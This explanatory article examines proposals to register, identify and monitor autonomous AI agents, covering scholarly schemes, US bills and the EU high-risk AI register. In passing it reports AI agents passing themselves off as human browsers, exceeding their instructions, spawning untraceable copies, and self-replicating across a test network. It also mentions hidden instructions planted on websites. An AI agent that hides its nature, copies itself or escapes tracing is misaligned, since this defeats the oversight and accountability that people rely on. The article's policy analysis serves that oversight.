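# Mandatory registration and monitoring of autonomous AI agents: privacy, misuse and accountability

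## What registering and monitoring an AI agent involves

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. Governments and scholars have proposed that agents be officially registered, as cars and companies are, so that anyone harmed can find a person or firm to hold responsible. Some proposals would also have someone monitor what agents do, or store records of it for later. The European Union already has a law requiring certain AI systems to be registered, members of the US Congress introduced two bills on agents in July and September 2026, and China has built a national identity system for agents.

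The case for registering and monitoring AI agents starts from the fact that nobody can sue a program. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that an agent has no body, persistent memory or legal standing, so a human or company behind it has to be responsible. Ordinary software raises the same problem in a milder form. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from ordinary software because they can work from loosely worded instructions, and from chatbots because they interact directly with the outside world instead of only with their user. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also single out the ability to act, and they list traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risk.

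What counts as an agent is less clear. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses practical thresholds instead of choosing among rival definitions. For example, a product had to be able to use its tools at least three times without help and to change things on a computer. A law requiring registration would also need a threshold, and the maker of a product just below it would not have to register it.

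### One flight, from request to receipt

Suppose Ana tells an agent to find and buy her a flight to Oslo on Friday for under 200 euros. The agent searches several airlines' websites, picks a flight, fills in the passenger form and pays with her card. Ana is the *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The company whose app she uses is the *provider*, which offers or runs the agent. If Ana downloaded a model and ran the agent on her own computer, she would be both principal and provider.

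An *identifier* is a code that singles out an agent. On a web request, it can be as simple as an extra line of data, according to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It can show only that some agent made a booking, or it can show which one. Its designers also have to decide who can read it. The agent may also carry *credentials*, which are digitally signed statements it can show to prove something about itself, for instance that Ana has authorised it to spend up to 200 euros.

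An agent's identifier is of little use without a *register*, a list of agents, providers or AI systems that others can check. The *registry operator* runs the register and holds its data. *Binding* is the recorded link between an agent and its principal. To create it, somebody checks that the principal is who they claim to be, then ties that identity to the agent or to its actions. An identifier alone establishes only that an agent took part, whereas registration, in the sense used in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), also ties the agent to an identified legal person.

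The provider can store an *action log*, a record of what the agent did and when. The airline will have its own log, but it will show only the booking, while the provider's may also show that the agent tried three other airlines first and read Ana's calendar to see when she was free.

*Monitoring* means checking an agent's actions as they happen, or its action logs afterwards. Live checks do not require anybody to store the actions. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues compare them to a messaging app whose filter deletes an abusive message immediately without anybody keeping the chat. In practice, some data may still be stored, and they note that Google's "no-logging" terms for its language models still allowed logs for 72 hours. Live checks work best against breaches of clear rules, such as a purchase above Ana's limit. If the monitor combines information from many agents, live checks could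 also flag a group that pushes prices up together, because the prices would move in step. They are bad at catching harm that appears late or shows only in the sum of many small cases. To catch that, somebody may have to keep logs for a long time, which puts privacy at greater risk.

*Tracing* goes in the other direction, from an agent's action back to its principal's real identity. If the agent malfunctions and books forty seats that Ana refuses to pay for, the airline needs to link the booking to the agent and the agent to Ana. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe tracing this way in their account of the Chinese system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Several of them come from the bodies that built or run that system. They concede that the person a trace identifies may not be the one responsible, because a fraudster can get somebody else to sign up.

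How much each party learns depends on the kind of register. In a public register, anyone can look up an identifier and read the principal's name. In a closed one, an airline dealing with the agent can confirm that a valid entry exists, but the operator withholds the name until someone with legal authority demands it.

| | No register | Public register | Closed register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Passenger's name and card details, often with no sign that an agent made the booking | The same, plus the identifier and Ana's name as principal | The same as without a register, plus the identifier and proof that somebody answers for the agent |
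| Provider | Ana's account, her instructions and what the agent did | The same | The same |
| Registry operator | No such body | Ana's name, the agent and the provider, as everyone else can see | Ana's name, the agent and the provider, and possibly each check that a service makes |
| Police | Nothing until they ask the airline, the card company and the provider | Ana's name, from a simple look-up | Ana's name, after a lawful demand to the operator |

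The airline knows a good deal about Ana even without a register, because her ticket carries her name. But the passenger may not be the principal, since an employer or a thief with her card could have sent the agent, and the airline may not realise that it is dealing with an agent. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven had published the stable technical details that let a website recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from.

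The provider's row stays the same because a register adds another holder of information about Ana without reducing what the provider holds. If the airline checks the identifier with the operator at every booking, the operator can also build a list of the services Ana's agent has visited, which no single airline could do.

### Models, systems, providers and running agents

The table is based on a register that lists Ana's own agent. A register could list something else, and what it lists largely determines how much personal data it holds.

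The model is the trained system, so two products that use the same model would share one entry in a register of models. Such a register would be short and would concern companies. It would not help the airline with forty unsold seats, because the airline could not use it to trace the booking to Ana or even to the app she used.

An AI system is the model plus whatever turns it into a product. The European register lists systems rather than individual customers' agents. Under *Article 49* of the EU AI Act, providers of most kinds of high-risk system must register themselves and the system before they put it on the market. One entry covers every customer, so Ana does not appear in the register.

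A register of AI agent providers can include private individuals as well as companies. The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) counts any user who operates an agent on their own behalf as a provider. Under the draft, a person who runs their own agent and wants it to use the big platforms' interfaces for agents would have to register.

A running agent is one copy working for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. A register of providers would need only one entry for a provider with a million customers, while a register of running agents that links each one to the person it acts for would need at least a million. If the operator also records when and where each agent acts, the register becomes a dated record of the tasks people delegate.

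Running agents are also the hardest to list. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that a copy is unique without tying it to particular hardware. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the software no longer exists and nobody can tell how many agents there were.

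They distinguish *thin* identity, which ties every action to a human principal, from *thick* identity, which tells agents apart as lasting units with goals of their own. They think law will eventually need both, because people cannot fully control what their agents do. Thin identity is enough for the airline, because it does not matter which of eighteen copies pressed "buy" if all of them can be traced to Ana. A register could therefore hold one entry for Ana's use of an agent, shared by all the copies. It would then hold less data but give a less precise record of what went wrong.

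### Three ways to compel registration

The simplest way to compel registration is to ban unregistered agents or systems. The European duty works this way, because providers must register a product before it reaches the market. The July 2026 amendment kept this duty even for systems that their providers have judged not to be high-risk, although the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that those providers now have to supply less information.

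Services can also refuse unregistered agents, as the AI AGENT Act would allow. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before its agent could use the interfaces that platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to open to agents. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered. The version that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July keeps this condition, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and is pending in committee. The firm also notes that the bill does not cover agents that take over the user's own browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. This is a large gap, because many agents already pass for Chrome, and an agent that can reach a platform this way has little need to register.

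Even without a law requiring it, banks or shops could decide to admit only agents with identifiers from providers they trust. Chan and colleagues raised this in 2024 as a way to reach agents that people run on their own machines, but noted that it would put users under strong pressure to choose an approved provider, however much that provider logs.

Public contracts are the remaining way to impose requirements on AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 9 September, would direct the US standards body NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, and monitoring it in real time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these standards when they buy and use agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). For other organisations,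 the standards would be voluntary guidance.

These measures would affect Ana differently. Under a ban, she might never be offered an unregistered agent. If services refuse unregistered agents, her booking would fail at the airline's website. She would notice the contract rule only if her employer works for the government. A purely voluntary scheme would avoid all these effects, but people who intend to misuse agents would not join it, which is the main scholarly argument for making registration mandatory.

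### Knowing that somebody answers, and knowing who

The airline wants to be sure that somebody will answer for the booking, and a register can provide that assurance without revealing Ana's name. Chan and colleagues stress in the 2025 paper that binding an identity to an agent does not make the identity public. The name may be open only to authorised parties, or the airline may learn only that a real person stands behind the agent. Similarly, a number plate shows other drivers that a car is registered without telling them who owns it.

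A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can narrow the disclosure further, because it lets a person show that a statement is true without handing over the data behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the example of someone proving that they are over 18 without giving a birth date. Ana's agent could use the same method to prove that a verified adult had authorised the purchase.

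China's design pursues the same end by dividing the information between two institutions. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agent is theirs, and the State Information Center knows the agent but not the person. Neither can identify Ana on its own, but a legal authority that compels both of them can. As He and colleagues acknowledge, no mathematical barrier prevents an improper request. The design protects Ana well from airlines and platforms but much less well from the state, so whether she should prefer it depends on whom she fears.

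Withholding the customer's name does not prevent tracking, either. If the agent shows the same identifier at every visit, a service can link the visits and build a profile of the unnamed customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a deep tension here, because the traceability that auditors need also makes it possible to follow a user from one service to the next. Using a different identifier for each service would reduce the problem but would make it harder to tell when one agent has caused trouble in several places.

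### The proportionality test

Lawyers have a standard way of asking whether a measure that limits a right, such as privacy, goes too far. The *proportionality test* consists of four questions:

1. Legitimate aim: does the measure serve a proper purpose?
2. Suitability: can it actually help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: would something less intrusive work as well?
4. Balance: is the gain worth the intrusion?

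The owner of a block of flats might want a hallway camera because thieves keep stealing bicycles. Stopping theft is a legitimate aim. The camera is suitable if it is placed where it can capture a thief's face clearly enough to identify them. It is unnecessary if a better lock on the bicycle room would stop the thefts. Even if no lock would help, the owner still has to weigh preventing a few thefts against recording when every tenant comes home and with whom. A measure that fails any of these questions fails the test.

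For agents, the aim is rarely disputed, since almost everyone wants fraud victims to have somebody to pursue. Suitability is less certain, because agents can be registered to straw principals or pass for human visitors. Necessity varies with the task. Ana's flight already leaves a card payment and an account with the provider, so the police can probably find her without any register. An agent that places scam phone calls may leave neither, so binding could help a lot in that case. The balance depends heavily on the choices above, especially whether the register lists companies or the agents of private people.

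### Privacy, misuse and the unsupervised operator

Privacy is the most obvious of three recurring worries. If people hand more of their affairs to agents, information about the agents becomes information about the people, and it is easier to collect because it passes through a few providers.

Another risk is misuse of the collected data. Officials or companies might use it for purposes other than the one they collected it for, which lawyers call *function creep*. A tax office, for example, might search the register for people whose agents book a lot of flights. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use a leaked log of identifiers to find users worth targeting and the websites their agents visit, where they could plant hidden instructions. They add that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

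The last worry is that nobody will supervise the registry operator. A register entry is useful only if somebody has checked it, and the record of private certifiers is not encouraging. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, often carried out none of the checks it advertised, and there is evidence that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A registry operator that skipped its checks could likewise make untrustworthy agents look vetted, while also holding the names of everyone registered.

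## Scholars' proposals for compulsory agent registration

Scholars' schemes for registering agents mostly build on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). In it, Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers, live monitoring and action logs to provide "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, where, why and how. To illustrate the slow harms that require logs to be kept for a long time, they describe an agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring good staff. The agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, makes the final choice and then reviews how its hires perform. If it is biased against some group, the bias may not be apparent in any single decision and may show only across many companies.

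They did not ask for a law. They wanted more study of the measures first, because the measures would reduce privacy and could concentrate power in a few companies.

The loss of privacy depends partly on who collects the data. A provider sees far more than any one website, but it can decide not to keep what its users type, which the 2024 paper mentions as one safeguard. Agents that people run on their own have no such provider, so Chan and colleagues suggested that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments. That would give firms that now only sell processor time a reason to look into what their customers do with it.

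*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by an overlapping group, expanded the role of the identifier. Chan and colleagues define an agent ID as a container of information about one running agent. It can hold certificates stating which tools the agent can use, what data it collects and how far it may act unsupervised. A website could warn users about agents that lack certain safeguards, much as a browser warns about a site without a secure connection. If the ID is also linked to a verified person or company, a court has evidence that the agent made a contract on their behalf. This link also makes it harder to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as thousands, for instance to swing an online vote.

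Leaked agent IDs could show attackers whom to target, and the danger grows with the amount of information each ID holds. An entry recording that an agent can spend money and read its user's email marks that agent as worth hijacking. The link between an agent and a person is also fragile, because someone can strip identity data from the agent's messages and can sometimes remove a watermark. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity instead, but that intermediary would in effect be a registry operator and would raise the same concerns.

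### An address for the court papers

Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics professor and a senior author of the 2025 paper, asked readers of Fortune magazine to imagine an agent that sells them faulty goods or steals their deposit (*How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, 2024). *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument.

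Hadfield's argument for registering agents starts from the fact that a claimant in a lawsuit needs a named defendant and an address for the papers. Companies that register have to name somebody who will accept legal documents, so a customer with a claim does not have to track down the shareholders. Agents have nothing comparable. Even if the user is responsible, the people who deal with an agent may have no means of finding them. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, in which somebody tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail site within a few months. Such an agent might order stock, rent a warehouse, hire people and set prices, and a supplier who was never paid would want to know who the other party to the contract was.

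This argument is attractive because it does not depend on who ought to pay. If a legislature makes users or developers liable without proof of fault, claimants need to be able to identify them. If it makes agents legal persons that can own property and appear in court, the court needs a record of which agent owns what. Either choice requires a register. Private companies could run their own, but Hadfield points out that a private register can only govern the people who have joined it, and someone injured by an agent may not be a member.

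Hadfield would also require anyone who does business with an agent to check that its registration is valid, as an employer must check that a recruit may work in the country. The register would then work more like a licensing system, because an agent's trading partners would have to stop dealing with it if the authorities revoked its entry. This "off-switch" could stop a dangerous agent quickly, but a government could use it just as effectively against an agent whose principal it dislikes. The risk of abuse would depend on who may revoke an entry, on what grounds and with what right of appeal.

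### The A-corp, step by step

Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People own it, but AI agents run it. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. If Ana used one for her travel bookings, it would work like this:

1. Ana forms the A-corp and discloses that she owns it. If she sells it, the sale takes effect only when somebody records it publicly.
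2. A national register stores the A-corp's number, its owner and its public key. This key is one half of a pair of codes. Whoever holds the private half can sign a message, and anyone with the public half can check the signature.
3. Ana gives the private key to an AI manager. The manager can pass narrower permissions to other agents, so that one may only search for flights and another may spend up to 200 euros.
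4. The agent that books the flight presents a signed credential to the airline.
5. The airline checks the signature against the register, which should take a fraction of a second. The register can also publish the limits on the agent's authority. A booking above the limit would then fail, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
6. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back through each permission to the A-corp, and from there to Ana.

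The law would treat anything an agent does with a valid credential as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not argue in its defense that a copy had exceeded its instructions.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make agent registration compulsory. Agents would have to be registered and show a credential before taking economically significant actions, and businesses would have to check it. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. Unregistered agents might lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented a false credential could face civil and criminal penalties. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

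The scheme is supposed to protect Ana's name. Arbel and colleagues compare it to paying by card, where the shop learns that the card is valid but the bank keeps the customer's details unless a legal order compels it to hand them over. But they also want ownership disclosed when an A-corp forms, and they say that A-corps publicly tie the actions of AIs to known humans. If the airline can look up an A-corp's owner by its number, leaving Ana's name off the credential does very little to protect her identity. The protection works only if ordinary users of the register cannot see the ownership entry. (China's identity system is also meant to provide accountability without disclosure.) The public spending limits are also a problem, because a seller who can see that Ana's agent may pay up to 200 euros has less reason to offer it a seat for 120.

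### Registration in exchange for protection

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would persuade people to register by offering them something. Kevin Werbach's scheme has three levels:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration adds its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the registrant gets legal protection, with limited liability as the main incentive.
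- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to cover claims, and a contract in a form that both people and software can read, which settles how the parties resolve disputes.

Under limited liability, a claimant can normally reach only what the business owns, not the private wealth of the person behind it. Courts could withdraw this protection from people who abused it. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk of agents, and insurance to give people another reason to register. Other writers cite *Agents, Inc* among the registration proposals, but its abstract describes a cycle that does not depend on government mandates, so the paper is an argument that compulsion may be unnecessary.

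*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter scheme. Every agent that does anything consequential would need a registry entry, preferably from its creation, because a later entry cannot show who authorised the agent's earlier actions. Software on each side would check the agent's authority before it acts, whereas Werbach's bonds and dispute procedures apply afterwards. The scheme also has the fullest provisions for supervising the registry operator, which would be independent of every company that makes or uses agents and would owe duties of independence, accuracy and confidentiality to a court or regulator.

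| | Hadfield | Arbel and colleagues | Werbach | *Law at the Speed of AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the register lists | Agents, with whoever answers for them | A-corps, their owners and their public keys | Agents, at three levels of detail | Agents and the data they act on, each tied to a legal person |
| Who must register | Every agent | Eventually, every agent that takes economically significant actions | Nobody, but registering brings protection | Every agent in consequential activity |
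| Who checks | Anyone who does business with the agent | Businesses, which may share liability if they do not | Insurers, courts and trading partners, if they wish | Software on each side, before the agent acts |
| Who can see the principal | Anyone, since the record is public | Supposedly not the business in an ordinary sale | The record names the responsible deployer | The register's record is "name-blind" |
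| Who runs it | The government | The state or a body it designates | A decentralised blockchain | The government or an accredited independent registrar |

### The argument for compulsion

Put together, the case that Hadfield and Arbel and colleagues make runs roughly as follows:

1. When an agent does harm, some person or company should answer for it.
2. Without a register, the victim often cannot find that person or company.
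3. Voluntary registers miss the people most likely to do harm.
4. So the law should make registration compulsory.

Even if voluntary registers miss wrongdoers, it does not follow that compulsory ones catch them. The argument also depends on the premise that compulsion would reach the people whom a voluntary register misses, and most of the difficulty is in defending that premise.

### Does existing law already give victims a defendant?

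Few people dispute that somebody should answer for harm caused by AI agents, but some argue that this doesn't require new mechanisms. Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of the concerns about AI agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. They point to client-server architecture, in which one program sends a request and a program under somebody else's control decides whether to grant it. On this view, an airline's best protection against an agent that books forty seats is a website that refuses to sell that many to one customer.

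Courts can also act under existing law. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also argues that companies cannot escape negligence claims by saying that an agent surprised them. The test is whether they could foresee the kind of harm, and published incidents have made it well known that agents exceed their instructions. California identified OpenAI as a defendant without a register when it sued the company in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models.

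Others find the existing rules a poor fit. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that tort law traditionally relies on a clear causal link between a person's intent and the harm, but an agent can produce results that nobody intended. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that few legal regimes make people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, also finds current agency law (the rules on acting for somebody else) inadequate, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

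This dispute is mostly about what a defendant owes, whereas a register shows who the defendant is. The passenger in the Air Canada case knew whose chatbot it was, because it was on the airline's website. Shruti Rajagopalan's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes cases where one firm builds and runs the agent, cases where the developer and the deployer are separate but known, and cases where no identifiable person is responsible. A register adds little in the first two but could matter in the third.

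Arbel and colleagues argue that finding the human behind an agent will not be enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, they reason, nobody would want the law to punish only Walmart, which might have had no way of knowing. They want agents to face consequences too, by losing A-corp assets. But A-corps have limited liability by default, which conflicts with the aim of giving victims somebody to pursue. If an A-corp holds only 200 euros and its agent books forty airline seats, the airline may recover only 200 euros. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold the owners of underfunded companies liable, that businesses may refuse to deal with such companies, and that limited liability gives people a reason to sign up. They would consider full liability if experience showed a need for it.

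### How often does the trail go cold?

The claim that victims *often* cannot trace an agent has less evidence than its importance to the argument suggests. Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional story set in 2030. Most popular agents do not tell websites that they are agents, but a website can know who a customer is without noticing that the customer is an agent.

Chan and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that many services already identify users. Banks must check who their customers are, and an agent that logs in to a user's account acts under that account. Chan and colleagues see gaps where an account is linked only to a pseudonym, where agents deal directly with other agents, and where someone other than the user, such as an insurer, has taken on part of the responsibility. These gaps may widen as more agents trade with each other. For now, they support a weaker premise,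 that victims sometimes cannot find the principal, mainly where no account or payment links the agent to anyone.

Some agents may have no principal left to find. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), Pearson and a co-author from the blog Marginal Revolution call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. People already set agents free on purpose. An owner may also die, disappear, or operate from a country that foreign courts cannot reach, such as North Korea. A register would still name such an owner, but that would not help the victim. Money set aside in advance, as in Werbach's highest level, would help more.

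Some remedies do not require anybody's name. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which are ways to undo what an agent has done, and layers of oversight that let a person step in. They note that these tools are useful even if few people adopt them, whereas an ID is useful only if others recognise it. If the airline could cancel the forty seats within an hour, it might never need to find Ana. This matters for the necessity question in the proportionality test, because a rollback could repair some harms with much less personal data, although it could not recover a deposit that a fraudster had already spent.

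### Who stays out of a voluntary register?

Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why market pressure will not be enough:

- Some victims never choose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian whom an AI-driven car hits had no chance to ask for its credentials.
- Some agents will lie about who they belong to.
- Some trading partners prefer anonymity themselves, such as a buyer of illegal goods.
- Some businesses would rather not look, since checking costs money and a business that did not know is harder to blame.

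Incentives like Werbach's do not answer these points very well. Limited liability appeals to people who expect they might be sued and have something to lose, but it is of no use to a fraudster who plans to vanish.

Another weakness appears in ERC-8004, an existing standard for listing agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone can create an entry, and an entry does not show that a distinct operator stands behind it or that the agent does anything. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that people had registered 530,266 identities by 1 September 2026. The standard also lets people leave feedback on agents, but the 505,567 pieces of feedback came from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address wrote all the feedback on one of the blockchains.

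These figures reflect badly on voluntary registers, but they do not in themselves support making registration compulsory. The register is full of meaningless entries because nobody checks them, and a compulsory register without checks could fill up with them even faster.

### Would compulsion reach them?

Both Hadfield and Arbel et al. address the objection that malicious operators will not register. They argue that the rule does not rely on operators' cooperation, because an agent has to deal with businesses in order to trade, and the law would forbid businesses to deal with unregistered agents.

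*Law at the Speed of AI* applies this to the extreme case of AI that copies itself. It reports a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Nobody would register such copies, but they would still need computing power and money, and businesses that checked credentials would refuse to provide either. A register would not stop them from taking over badly protected devices. The scheme would also work better the more agents were registered, so the paper argues for registration from the start, before unregistered agents are everywhere.

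In a critique of Pearson's essay, James Broughel asks how anyone can impose a duty on an agent that, by definition, nobody answers for. He objects that in practice the duty shifts to companies that sell computing power or handle payments, which would be liable for dealing with an unregistered agent that has no money behind it. This is a serious drawback, because a payment company that risks a lawsuit if it accepts the wrong customer, and loses only a small fee if it refuses, will refuse doubtful cases, including many harmless ones. Supporters can answer that banks already work under similar rules, and that limiting the duty to risky fields would spare most businesses.

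A valid entry can also name a fraudster's stand-in, or a fraudster can steal an A-corp's private key. In both cases, the airline's check would succeed. People have evaded compulsory phone registration by similar means, and agents give them more opportunities. Arbel and colleagues note that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

The simplest way to evade registration is for an agent to pose as a person. Arbel and colleagues promise that people who act for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent that passes for a human customer, as many already do, would need no credential. Businesses that shared liability for unregistered agents would then have a strong reason to ask every customer to prove that they were human. Ana might have to identify herself even when she books the flight on her own. Compulsory registration would catch careless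 operators and those who need banks and large platforms. It would probably miss many determined fraudsters unless it also reduced the privacy of people who do not use agents.

### What counts as one agent

A register also needs rules for which agents to include. AI Frontiers, an online publication, proposes pseudonymous IDs tied to a principal through a third-party register, and notes that the system would have to cover agents with lifespans from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. Sub-agents make this harder. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created another, so someone who stopped a harmful agent might leave its sub-agents running.

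Arbel and colleagues explain why copies of an AI model are not simply separate agents. Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. They run on the same model, yet they may compete for the same money. Two copies with a common goal might cooperate so closely that punishing one would be pointless unless the other also lost something. But observers cannot determine an agent's goals by examining its internal workings, and agents that behave alike may have different goals.

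Blockchain designers also struggle to tell agents apart. Systems that limit each person to one account can identify people by their face, iris or network of acquaintances, but copying an agent takes almost no effort. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that no current standard guarantees that agents in a vote are distinct entities. It suggests that designers could define a distinct agent by its model's fingerprint, a statement from its operator or a deposit of money.

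Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the need to count AI agents. An A-corp's AI manager needs the company's money to pursue its goals, so it has reason to share control only with agents that share those goals. If it misjudges them, they waste the money, and the A-corp can no longer pay for the computing power it runs on. Over time, they argue, each surviving A-corp will behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so the law can deal with it without knowing how many copies of an AI it contains. The argument is ingenious, but it relies on a prediction about how markets of AI agents will behave, and it assumes that badly run A-corps fail before they do much damage.

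Arbel and colleagues doubt that agents would form a new A-corp for every copy, because registering and funding each one costs money. They point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But AT&T has little to gain from hiding, whereas people who do want to hide already use companies that own other companies, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the article. Higher fees would discourage people from forming many A-corps, but would also price out those who want an agent only for a few errands a year.

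A single entry for all of Ana's copies is enough for tracing harm. It would also strengthen Hadfield's off-switch, since a banned operator could otherwise return a minute later under a new number. A single entry would not work for a rule that depends on the agents themselves, such as one vote per agent in an online organisation, because one person could still own all the voters.

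## The EU register of high-risk AI systems

Unlike the registers scholars have proposed, the EU's is already law. On the most literal reading of that law, companies have had to register since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, does not expect the database to be ready until the second half of 2027.

### Who has to register

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The register covers systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, but not those that are safety components in products such as lifts or medical devices. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

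Article 49 of the EU AI Act compels three groups to register before they sell or use a system in these areas:

- Providers must register themselves and the system.
- Providers that have concluded that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must register it anyway. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.
- Public authorities and EU institutions that use a high-risk system must register themselves and that use, as must anyone acting on their behalf.

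Systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help to run a water supply, go into national registers instead.

A private company that uses a high-risk system made by another company does not have to register, although it may do so voluntarily under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A bank could therefore run credit-scoring software on every customer without appearing in the register, which would list only the software and its maker. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but the registration rules do not guarantee one.

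### What an entry contains

The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the official list of fields as amended in July 2026, has a separate section for each of the three groups. Providers of high-risk systems must enter the most information, including the system's purpose, the data it uses and a brief description of how it works. They must also upload the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. All three groups must keep their entries up to date.

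Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section and contain less:

| | Public section | Closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, product name, purpose, data used and how the system works, whether it is still on sale, EU countries, any certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions | Contact details, product name, purpose, whether it is still on sale, EU countries |
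| Provider that considers its system exempt | Contact details, product name, purpose, the exemption it relies on, whether the system is still on sale | Contact details, product name, purpose, whether the system is still on sale |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Contact details, link to the provider's entry |

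The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the register's public section to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. When a company tests an unfinished system in real-world conditions, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see the entry, unless the company agrees to make it public.

Registrants supply all these facts themselves. Article 71 requires the Commission to give them technical and administrative support but does not require it to check their entries. The register could therefore have the same weakness as the blockchain lists described earlier. However, most of its registrants are established companies, and a national authority that follows up an entry can fine a provider for misleading answers.

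### The closed section for police and border systems

Only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read the closed section. For the uses registered there, the supervisor is normally the country's data protection authority or a body with similar independence, so the police do not supervise themselves.

*Annex II*, from the European civil liberties group Statewatch, reprints the register's list of fields and marks in bold italics those that police and border systems may leave out. The criticism is that the most intrusive public uses are the least visible. A local council that uses AI to sort benefit claims has to publish a summary of how the system affects people's rights, but a police force that uses AI to assess suspects does not, even though a mistake could lead to someone losing their liberty. An asylum seeker cannot choose another government to decide their claim, and may never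 find out that officials used AI to assess it.

The Commission's welcome page justifies hiding these systems only by calling them "security-relevant". That is a reasonable argument for hiding some of the fields, since a smuggler who knew which data a border system relies on could try to avoid detection. It is much harder to see how a criminal would benefit from learning that a police force has bought a particular product or assessed its effects on fundamental rights. A public entry with the authority's name and the system's purpose, plus a closed entry with the technical details, would protect most operations with less secrecy.

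The need to keep information from criminals also does not explain why the closed entries are shorter, since only officials can read them. Shorter entries would limit the damage if somebody broke into the database, but they give supervisors less information.

Under the July 2026 amendment, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the authority that polices the AI market for documents they need, and that authority must obtain them from the provider or user where necessary. However, an equality body cannot read the register's closed section, so it might not know that a system exists.

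### The Commission as registry operator

Article 71 makes the Commission the "controller" of the database, which in EU data protection law means the body that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. The database may contain personal data only where the Act makes it necessary, which in practice means the names and contact details of the people who register a system and have the authority to represent the company or public body. It holds far less personal data than some registers that EU courts have ruled on.

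The AI Act leaves existing data protection law in place, so the Commission must keep these details secure, delete them when it no longer needs them and let the people concerned see and correct them. It must also report serious breaches to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. These duties matter most for the closed section, where a leak could reveal which officials and suppliers' staff work on police surveillance.

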